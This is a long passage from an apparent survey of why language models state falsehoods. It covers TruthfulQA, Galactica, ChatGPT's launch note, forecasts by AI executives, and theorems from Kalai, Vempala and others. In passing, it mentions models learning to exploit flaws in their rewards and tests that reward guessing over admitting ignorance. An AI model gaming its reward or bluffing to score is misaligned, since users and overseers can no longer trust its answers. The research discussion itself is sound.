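Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models, because the imitation objective doesn't encourage a model to match its confidence to its own knowledge. He saw reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, as a partial remedy because a consistently overconfident model would receive less reward. But a reward that captures what people want is hard to specify, and a model may learn to exploit its flaws. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitating model, but Gao pointed out that the standard penalty doesn't distinguish useful corrections of confidence from other changes.

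Gao's post makes an argument but reports no experiment. Gao wrote that the effect "definitely happens in GPT-2/3", but GPT-3 also made errors for other reasons, and Gao did not try to measure how many came from this one. The argument is also strongest for a model that imitates perfectly. A real model might learn a more helpful rule from its examples, such as "answer when the information is there and decline when it isn't", particularly if the people writing the examples find out what the model knows.

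### TruthfulQA

Gao's mechanism concerns information that the model lacks. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) studied cases where the training text contains an answer but the answer is wrong. They used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false statements that have a high probability in the training text. They contrasted these with failures to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). As models grow and learn their training text better, they should fail to learn less often but produce more imitative falsehoods.

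The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. The median question is nine words long. One asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

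An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. "No comment" and "I don't know" therefore count, as does a true but irrelevant remark. Since a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing every question, the researchers judged whether each answer was informative as well as truthful. To automate later evaluations, they trained a smaller GPT-3 to imitate their verdicts on truth. Its verdicts matched theirs on 90% to 96% of answers from model families absent from its training data, but it was less accurate on long or carefully qualified answers.

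To compare models with people, one person answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. Another person chose between a true and a false answer for 100 questions and disagreed with the answer key on 7% of them. The key is therefore slightly uncertain, but far too little to explain the gap between people and models.

| Who answered | True | Informative | Both |
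|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Human participant | 94% | Not reported | 87% |

The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for the person, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the uninformative answer "You smash a mirror," while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were also less truthful in two other families, GPT-Neo/J and GPT-2.

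However, the share of answers that were true but uninformative fell from about 23% for the smallest GPT-3 to 2% for the largest, while the share that were both true and informative rose a little. Among informative answers, about one in five was true at every size. So the larger models' written answers were less truthful mostly because fewer of them were empty remarks and more were attempts at a real answer. The encouraging prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but nearly all of the gain came from uninformative ones. The share that were both true and informative rose by only about three percentage points.

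The evasiveness of small models doesn't entirely explain the finding about size. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities a model gave to the true and false reference answers. A model can't give an evasive answer in this format, and larger models still did worse. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 12% less truthful than a version with 125 million parameters, and no model was significantly better than random guessing.

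TruthfulQA has good answers to the worry that its questions were selected because they defeated the largest GPT-3. Larger GPT-Neo/J models were also less truthful, although the questions were not filtered against them. Larger models did better when one to three words were changed to turn a question into ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions was not the problem. Rewording the original questions made little difference. On the 380 questions not tested on GPT-3 beforehand, the average truth scores from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest were 0.378, 0.316, 0.258 and 0.284 on a scale from 0 to 1, so truthfulness still fell with size until the largest model.

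Four later systems did better than the original GPT-3, according to results from outside groups that Lin and colleagues reported in an appendix. The systems were InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned to human preferences; WebGPT, which could search the web; an Anthropic model trained to behave as if a prompt asking for honesty were always present; and DeepMind's Gopher, whose training text had been more heavily filtered. WebGPT did best but still scored far below the human. On the multiple-choice version, the largest Anthropic, Gopher and InstructGPT models scored better than smaller ones, whereas larger models had previously done worse. The old pattern returned when Anthropic's model was tested without its special training.

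This supports the original paper's conclusion that fine-tuning with some other objective was more promising than scale alone. It also shows that larger models are not always less truthful, although progress with size was slow. A straight-line extrapolation predicted that an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice version, where people scored 95%, though the researchers who made this estimate expected faster improvement in practice.

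TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular myths, which appear many times in the training text. It provides little evidence about the made-up court cases and references that later became notorious, because a made-up reference may not be in that text at all. TruthfulQA warned that its questions did not come from real users, and that a good score would not show that a model was truthful in specialised fields or long answers.

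### Galactica and ChatGPT

In November 2022 two companies launched models that had very different aims but fairly similar flaws. One was Meta's Galactica, which had up to 120 billion parameters. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, presented it as a possible new interface for science. They trained it on 106 billion tokens, mostly from 48 million scientific papers, and added special markers so that it could predict a citation for any passage. They hoped that such models would eventually write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles.

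Taylor and colleagues wrote that storing information in a network is less reliable because the model may blend facts together, which they called hallucination, but they mentioned this only in passing under related work. Their list of limitations includes a bias towards popular papers and the lack of access to paywalled ones, but not invented facts. They put the need for "assurances that their generations are correct and factual" under future work. The demonstration website warned visitors that language models can hallucinate and told them to check the output. Scientists quickly posted authoritative-looking nonsense from the demonstration, and Meta took it down within three days.

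Galactica was also a test of the popular explanation that models repeat falsehoods because the internet is full of them. If that were the reason, a model trained on scientific papers should do much better. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the largest Galactica scored 26%, slightly better than the 21% scored by OPT, Meta's general-purpose model with 175 billion parameters. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the data alone could not explain why models do poorly. Galactica's scores rose only slowly with size, from 19% for the smallest version.

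Two weeks later, at the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) put the problem at the top of its list of limitations: "ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." It gave three reasons why this was difficult to fix:

- During reinforcement learning, there was no "source of truth" to check answers against. People ranked the answers, and people can prefer a wrong answer that reads well.
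- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
- Supervised training, in which the model learns from conversations that people have written, "misleads the model". The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, and the people writing the examples only know what they know themselves.

The launch note's point about supervised training is Gao's argument in one sentence. Its point about caution describes a real trade-off that was missing from most earlier warnings. OpenAI explained the problem better in this note than the critics did in almost everything they wrote, though it was the company with the most reason to play the problem down.

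It is weaker as a warning because OpenAI gave no error rate, did not identify who might be harmed, and followed the list of limitations with a sample that shows progress. A user asks about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT describes how excited he was, whereas ChatGPT replies that Columbus died in 1506. The sample is fair evidence that false premises had become less of a problem, but it could easily leave readers thinking that the problem was nearly gone.

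The limitation was publicly known. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) quoted the sentence in January, and *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a newsletter item about the first wave of public testing, had the main point in its title. Borji (2023) soon catalogued eleven categories of ChatGPT failure, including factual errors.

### How the documents compare

In the table, "Partly" means the paper mentions a question without developing it, or discusses a related one. "No" means the question is not part of the paper's main argument.

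| Document | Unintended falsehood | Cause | Effect of scale | Who would rely on it | Specific enough to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2001 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-2 model card, as quoted by Hugging Face | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
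| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Bender, Gebru and co-authors, 2021 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2021 | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
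| Gao, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Taylor and colleagues, Galactica, 2022 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT launch note, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |

Several of these grades are debatable. Galactica gets "Partly" for users because its developers expected scientists to rely on it but saw this mainly as a benefit. Bender and Koller get "Partly" in the last column because their octopus thought experiment suggests a test, but almost no result could disprove their central claim about meaning. The ChatGPT note gets the same grade because researchers can test the causes OpenAI named, but the word "sometimes" is compatible with nearly any error rate.

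The strongest warnings all date from the last four months of 2021, when researchers had had more than a year to study GPT-3. Noticing the falsehoods by then deserves somewhat less credit than Marcus's suspicion of the mechanism in 2001, but saying what would and would not eliminate them deserves more.

### The optimistic forecasts of 2023

In June 2023 two heads of AI companies publicly predicted that hallucination would soon recede. One of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, said in New Delhi that "we will get the hallucination problem to a much, much better place". He thought it would take "a year and a half, two years", and added that "at that point we won't still talk about these". He also joked that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth did (O'Brien, 2023).

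Altman's deadline fell between December 2024 and June 2025. His prediction that hallucinations would be in "a much, much better place" is too vague to grade without choosing a test. He also predicted that people would stop talking about them, and that was wrong. OpenAI itself published *Why language models hallucinate* in 2025, and in 2026 three chatbots still gave Kalai and colleagues three different false expansions of the same abbreviation.

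Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* describes the exchange that followed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?", and Marcus said that he had offered to bet $25,000. According to Marcus, Suleyman then defined "largely eliminated" so that a model could still be wrong 20% of the time. Marcus was describing an opponent's position and may not have done so accurately, but if he did, the forecast was far weaker than it sounded. Nobody could have settled the bet without knowing which questions the 20% referred to, because the same model may rarely err on school geography but often err on obscure biographies.

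"By 2025" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, but hallucinations had not been "largely eliminated", in the ordinary sense of the phrase, at either point. In *Agents of action*, his later outlook for 2025, Suleyman promised AI that would be "way smarter and more accurate", which is much easier to achieve.

Crovitz predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024 because business customers would insist on it. He is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for use in a chatbot, so he was also describing a market for his product. He blamed much of the problem on misinformation in the training data, but the Galactica result from the previous year should have made him doubt that cleaner sources would be enough.

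Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, was less hopeful. She told O'Brien that models are designed to predict the next word and so "there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately". Bender told him, "This isn't fixable." ChatGPT had been out for eight months by then, so this was not an early warning. But Bender also expected that as models got better, their remaining errors would be in more obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. Researchers can check that prediction, and it is more useful than her claim in the same interview that a model's correct statements are correct "by chance". A model that names the right capital for nearly every country isn't doing so by chance in any ordinary sense.

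### Hindsight, and what the warnings missed

People predicted many harms from language models between 2019 and 2022, and a list of early warnings compiled today favours those that came true. A paper also looks more accurate if one remembers a single correct sentence and forgets the rest. A fair test would count every prediction each author made, including the failures, and nobody seems to have done this.

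The objection is a strong one against the vaguer documents. A warning that a statistical system will sometimes be wrong contains almost no information, and GPT-3's errors were already plain to see. OpenAI's main fear in 2019, misuse, was also slower to materialise. With its final GPT-2 release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, and someone judging the forecasts then would have called the fear exaggerated. But by the time Crovitz was writing, NewsGuard had counted 566 websites that published false news stories apparently produced with AI.

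This objection has less force against Gao, Lin and colleagues, and Weidinger and colleagues. They gave reasons why the problem would persist as models grew. Altman and Suleyman, who were well informed and had a lot at stake, later publicly predicted that it would be mostly over in two years, so the claim that it would persist was not a platitude. Their forecasts may be famous because they failed, which would be the same selection effect in the other direction. That is a reason to give more weight to the arguments and to TruthfulQA's measurements than to whether optimists or pessimists predicted better.

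Even the good warnings had gaps. Most critics treated a model as a machine that always makes things up, which made it hard to ask whether it could learn to recognise questions it can't answer. The researchers who did think about abstention addressed only part of the problem. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as fully truthful and measured informativeness separately, so their table shows how much of an apparent gain in honesty came from declining to answer. OpenAI saw that a more cautious model declines some questions it could answer correctly. Gao wanted models to ask when they lacked information.

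None of these writers considered that the tests developers use to compare models might encourage guessing. Gao expected reinforcement learning to push models towards calibration, reasoning that overconfidence would lose reward. Whether it does depends on the reward for admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing.

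## Statistical proofs that pretraining leads to false statements

Gao argued in 2021 that a model trained to imitate people will state its guesses as flatly as people state what they know. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a related theorem, which gives a minimum rate of false statements for a certain kind of pretrained model. Anyone who has the training data can estimate most of that minimum by counting. Vempala and the OpenAI researchers Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang then extended the proof to questions and to the answer "I don't know". They released the extension as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

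A proof that pretraining leads to false statements can't apply to every language model, because a model that abstains on every question never errs, and neither does one that picks an error-free training text at random and repeats it. The proof must rely on some property that pretraining produces and that these two useless models lack.

That property is calibration, which Kalai and Vempala define for whole pieces of information. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average frequency of z in the kind of text it was trained on. The model that only says "I don't know" is not calibrated because people often state facts. The repeating model is not calibrated either, because new text keeps including facts that were not in the training sample.

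Calibration over single words would not be enough for the proof. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated in this way, but they write mostly gibberish.

### Writing valid text and recognising it

The extended proof compares writing valid text with judging whether a text is valid. A model that writes only valid text has, in effect, ruled out every error it might have written. If nothing in the training data distinguishes valid text from errors, the model can't rule the errors out, so it will write some of them.

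Kalai and colleagues make this precise with the following quantities:

- V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each.
- p is the probability distribution that the training texts come from. It gives no probability to errors.
- p̂ is the model's own distribution, and err = p̂(E) is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
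- err_iiv is the misclassification rate on a test called "Is it valid?". Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked at random from E. The model serves as the classifier: a text counts as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise.
- δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts above that threshold. It is the gap between how often the model writes texts from T and how often such texts really occur.

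The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof is short. The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text.

1. Suppose it accepts an error. The test includes that error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, or more than twice as often. The model therefore writes these errors at a rate at least twice what they add to err_iiv.
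2. Suppose it rejects valid texts. The test includes each of them with probability p(x)/2, so twice what they add to err_iiv is p(B), the share of real text that falls at or below the threshold.
3. The model also puts about p(B) of its probability at or below the threshold, give or take δ. Valid texts can account for very little of this, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ, must fall on errors.
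4. Adding the two kinds of error gives the theorem.

Suppose writers who mention a certain person's birthday give the date 90% of the time and otherwise say they don't know it, but the training data contains none of the texts that give the date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

| What the model does | Error rate | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors |
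|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date 90%, "I don't know" 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Below zero |
| 90% spread evenly over all dates, "I don't know" 10% | 89.8% | 90% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 90% | 90% | Below zero |
| One wrong date 90%, "I don't know" 10% | 90% | 90.3% | 90% | Below zero |

The first model could be right only by luck. The second is what pretraining should produce, and the bound is almost exact for it. The model that always abstains has the same misclassification rate, but its δ is large, so the bound doesn't require it to make errors. The last model also has a large δ but is wrong nearly all the time, which shows that a poorly calibrated model can be truthful but won't necessarily be.

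### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimises a penalty, the average of −log p̂(x) over real texts. Suppose that 70% of what a model writes lies above the threshold, but only 60% of real text does. Multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by about 0.64, and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one, would bring the model's share down to 60% and reduce the penalty. This means that training had not yet minimised the penalty.

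In general, if s is the factor that multiplies those probabilities, δ is the size of the slope of the training penalty with respect to s at s = 1. This slope is zero at a minimum of the penalty. The argument requires the network to be flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment and training to get close to at least a local minimum. Both seem likely for large models. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can also check δ directly by comparing how many training texts and generated texts lie above the threshold.

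A small δ is a much weaker condition than full calibration because it concerns a single threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything. The theorem is stronger because it needs only this weaker condition.

The available evidence on real models is indirect. After pretraining, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate, but the match was weaker after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala cite this result but point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the calibration in their theorem.

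The proof does not depend on the model writing one token at a time. The same bound would apply to a program that produced entire pages at once, if it fitted the same distribution. OpenAI's preprint notes that people also speak one word at a time. On this account, the errors come from trying to match the distribution of human text from a limited sample. Predicting the next token is one way of doing that, but it is not the source of the errors, as the popular explanation that models hallucinate because they are "just autocomplete" suggests.

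### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is useful only if someone can work out err_iiv. An idea of Alan Turing's makes this possible for facts that follow no pattern.

Turing wanted to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next item from a source will be one that has not appeared before. His estimate is the share of items in the sample that are singletons, meaning they appear exactly once. This works because an item picked at random from the sample would be new to someone who had seen only the rest exactly when it is a singleton. A sample of 1,000 birthday notices that includes 200 singletons therefore suggests that about 20% of further notices will concern someone new.

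Kalai and colleagues apply this to a simplified world of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list, independently of every other question. Writers answer a given question with some fixed probability and otherwise abstain. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples.

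The main step in the proof is a change in the order of events. If the training data never answer a question, the trained model would be the same whatever the answer was. One can therefore imagine nature choosing the answer after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 73 of the 365 dates for some person. It then has a 20% chance of accepting the right date, and it will accept about 20% of the wrong ones as well. Its expected misclassification rate is one half, and it would be one half for any other number of accepted dates. Since the theorem doubles err_iiv, the minimum error rate for these questions comes out at roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

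err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with √N allows for an unrepresentative sample.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated program that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every answer in the training data. For other questions, it abstains as often as writers do and otherwise picks an answer at random. This program is Gao's imitator, and it shows why adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data is not enough by itself, because those examples reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge rather than the model's.

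### Birthdays and capitals

The best-known statement of the result, which appears in both versions of the extension, is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This leaves out the smaller terms, and they are not always small. With 364 wrong dates, a δ of zero and a singleton rate of 20%, the full formula gives:

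| Training examples (N) | 2/364 | Term with √N | Minimum error rate | Achievable by the memorising program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 32.9% | None | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.5% | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

For a million examples, ln N is about 13.8, so the term with √N is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 11.8%. Below about 330,000 examples, the minimum is negative and gives no information. N is the number of birthday statements, not words or web pages, so it could be fairly modest even in a corpus of trillions of words. The final column is an upper limit on the errors of one idealised program, and a real model could do much worse.

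The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose 200 people's birthdays appear once each and ten celebrities' birthdays appear 80 times each. About 95% of the people are singletons, but they account for only 200 of the 1,000 mentions, so the singleton rate is 20%. The error rate is likewise a share of responses when each person is asked about as often as their birthday appears in the training data. A user who asks only about obscure people should expect far more errors than the minimum, and one who asks only about celebrities should expect fewer.

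Country capitals, by contrast, nearly all appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is about zero and the formula gives no minimum error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but the theorem doesn't predict this, because errors can have other causes. Later experiments have largely supported the relation between singletons and errors.

The original 2023 theorem is too weak to be useful for the birthday example. At 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods from its lower bound on the hallucination rate. For birthdays, this is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The theorem was meant for facts with far more false alternatives, such as Kalai and Vempala's example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Almost any other combination of person, food, place,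 day and reason would be false. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, about half of the posts of this kind that a calibrated model generates should be false.

Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to doubt that a large enough corpus would mention every fact at least twice. Developers deliberately remove duplicates from training data, and in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear once stays about the same as the collection grows. Some facts, such as a detail in the minutes of a town meeting, may be written down only once.

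### How far the premises hold

The assumption that the training data contain no errors is the least troubling. Real data contain many errors, and TruthfulQA showed that models repeat them. Kalai and colleagues assume clean data to show that models can hallucinate even when their training data are correct. They reasonably expect noisier data to cause more hallucination, though this isn't part of the theorem.

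The assumption that facts are arbitrary, so that the answer to one question doesn't help with another, is harder to accept. Birthdays come close to this, but many facts are partly predictable. Someone's name is a clue to their nationality and approximate age, and if they order the same lunch every day, their order is easy to predict after a week. Kalai and Vempala concede that their assumptions may fail for facts with even a mild pattern, and that real documents, which contain many connected facts, might have a lower minimum hallucination rate than their idealised ones. The theorem does not cover facts that follow a rule, such as 17 < 124,398, which a model can get right even if nobody has ever written them down.

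The theorem also assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as the answers appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest that actual error rates may be even higher. But the rates could also be lower if people mostly ask chatbots about well-documented subjects. A proof about the training data can't settle this, because it depends on what users ask.

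The result's main limitation is that it depends on calibration. With a hundred million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the formula gives err + δ ≥ 18%. A base model has a δ near zero, so its error rate must be at least about 18%. A finished assistant can have a large δ and avoid these errors, mainly by abstaining on questions that a human writer would have answered. Kalai and Vempala say in their paper that its provocative title is not meant to imply that hallucination is unavoidable. OpenAI's preprint also rejects the claim by several other writers that no language model can avoid it. A program that answered from a fixed database of questions and answers, used a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know" would not hallucinate. The theorem therefore explains why false statements arise in pretraining, but not why they survive post-training, which the same researchers attribute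 to tests that reward guessing.

### Invented references and poorly fitting models

Invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations, and the singleton account does not explain them well. Because authors want their work noticed, even an uncited paper will probably appear on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes, so references should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala recognised this in 2023 and concluded that there was no statistical need for models to invent titles. The *Nature* version repeats the point and adds that it does not contradict the theorem. That is true, since a lower bound of zero is compatible with any number of errors, but it means that the theorem does not explain one of the cases that people most wanted explained.

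Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause, that the model is a poor fit for the task. They consider a neural network less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data. The classification theorem covers this case too. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can achieve, however much data it has. Then err is at least 2 × opt, minus the same two corrections as before.

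A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the two before it. In the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", the words before "her" and "his" are both "out of", so the model must give the same probabilities in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only choices, it will be wrong at least half the time. More training data would not help, but a model that can use earlier words would solve the problem.

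OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. If the two models had similar training data, the difference must come from how they handle the task.

For references, the explanation is plausible but much less developed. Nobody can yet calculate opt for a large network and a list of publications, so the theory does not predict how many references a model will invent, or which ones. The claim that references have a low singleton rate also rests on an argument about how academics behave, not a count. Famous papers certainly appear many times in the training data, but it is less clear that obscure conference papers do, particularly after developers have removed duplicate pages. If many such papers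 turned out to be singletons, the original account would explain more of these errors than it claims to.

### Whether giving up calibration helps

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that making a model less calibrated is not enough to prevent false statements. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model must innovate whenever its training data lack some facts, but an uncalibrated model can innovate too.

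Their argument keeps two of the 2023 paper's assumptions. There are at most K facts, far fewer than the number of possible statements, and every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be a fact. Let |U| be the number of absent statements. If the model produces one of them, that statement has at most a K/|U| chance of being a fact, so the model hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. The argument does not use calibration.

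That conclusion is weak on its own, because "hallucinates" here means only that the model gives some false statement a probability above zero, and Kalai and Vempala had already remarked that practically every language model does so. The result about rates is more informative. If there are a million absent statements for every fact, then with 99% confidence at least 99.99% of a model's innovation falls on false statements. Das and Srivastava call the model's two options scattering and spiking. If it spreads its probability over many new statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it concentrates on one, that one is almost certainly false.

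This bound does not weaken as the training data grow, whereas the 2023 bound, under the same two assumptions, eventually becomes trivial. The 2023 result therefore left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. More data may still make a model innovate less, but they don't make its innovations more accurate.

Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never stating anything new. The always-abstaining model and the question-and-answer database meet that condition, so they avoid hallucination, but the model in the earlier table that insists on one wrong date does not. This conclusion assumes that new truths look no different from new falsehoods, yet a model that adds numbers correctly routinely produces statements that are both new and true. The framework also does not define truth independently. For a model trained on samples of Wikipedia,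 any statement that does not occur in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

Das and Srivastava tested the relation on very small models that predict each word from the few words before it. In one experiment, they trained the models on a sample from 10,000 made-up biographical records, each with details such as a name, date of birth and employer. Every new record the models produced was false, so the rates of innovation and hallucination were identical. They acknowledge that this is expected with such unstructured data.

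For a more realistic test, they used 2,350 short customer reviews. They labelled about 900 generated texts by hand and also had four large language models judge them. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. However, they asked the judges whether each text was a review, not whether it was true. This nearly reverses the usual meaning of hallucination, because a garbled sentence would count as one and a fluent review with false claims about a restaurant would not.

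If the documents a program can look up are treated as part of its data, retrieval means that fewer of its statements count as new, but the program can still make statements that go beyond those documents. Das and Srivastava see more promise in feedback, where someone checks the model's output and developers adjust the model accordingly. The theorem assumes the model has no information about which new statements are true. Feedback supplies that information, so it could reduce hallucination without ending innovation.

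## Theorems that hallucination is unavoidable, and the replies

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model must make some false statements, but their theorem doesn't rule out an uncalibrated model that makes none. Other researchers have claimed that no language model can avoid hallucination. They start their proofs from very different premises and don't all define "hallucination" the same way.

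### Questions built to defeat a program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the diagonal argument, with which Georg Cantor proved that some infinite sets are larger than others. They treat a language model as a computable function, a program that accepts any text and always stops with an output. They represent the truth as another function, f, which gives exactly one correct output for each input. A model hallucinates, by their definition, if at every stage of its training on examples of f, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

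The proof constructs an f that defeats every model on a list:

1. List the models, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training. This works for any collection that a program can list. All current models belong to such a collection, because their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.
2. List all possible questions.
3. Let the correct answer to question 0 be anything other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 be anything other than model 1's answer, and so on.
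4. Every model is now wrong at least once. The function f is itself computable, because a program can run model i on question i and change the answer.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 1 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 2 | No | Yes | **No** |
| Correct answer, by construction | No | No | Yes |

If each question has more than two possible answers, the correct answer to question i can differ from the answers of all the models from 0 to i. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors. Xu and colleagues also conclude that a model can't eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own answers, because a model that checks itself is still a program and the same proof applies to it.

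The proof assumes only that language models are programs, so it applies equally to a spreadsheet. It also defines the truth to contradict the models' answers, whereas the capital of Australia doesn't depend on what any model outputs. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one. Their reply shows at most that there are questions the models would get wrong, not that anyone would ask them.

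Their list of hard problems is more concrete and includes writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 20 there are over a million such strings, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so no current model can write them all out as n grows. This is a real limit, but a model could reply that the list is too long. Taken literally, the definition counts even that reply as a hallucination, because it differs from f. Xu and colleagues are more lenient in their discussion and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But once a model answers a question from outside its training data, some f makes that answer wrong.

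Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger version, but deny that it matters in practice. They argue that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 20 onward makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one only about once in a million questions.

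They also prove that, for any truth and any distribution of questions, a suitable training procedure can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, given enough examples. The examples must come from the same distribution as users' questions and have acceptable answers. The proof uses rote memorisation. The program stores each training question with an answer and returns an empty text for any other question. There are only finitely many questions up to a given length, so a large enough sample will include nearly all the questions users ask.

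"Large enough" may be impossibly large. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that no method can do much better in the worst case without further assumptions about language. Their result is a good reply to the claim that computability makes real models hallucinate, but it gives no reason to expect hallucination to become rare.

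The memorising program also never outputs a false statement. It fails only by returning empty answers, which most people would call abstentions. Under the usual definition, it doesn't hallucinate, even with a small training set.

### Valid output and complete output

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) reached a more hopeful result using a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, and it can stand for everything that is true. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one by one in any order. After each string, a program must produce a string from the same language that the opponent has not yet revealed. The program receives no feedback on whether it has succeeded.

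Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one program can win this game for every such list, meaning it eventually stops producing invalid strings. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for many lists, no program can identify the language the opponent picked. A program can therefore learn to produce only valid strings without ever determining exactly which strings are valid. But it can't detect when it has made its last error, and its output may shrink to a narrow part of the language.

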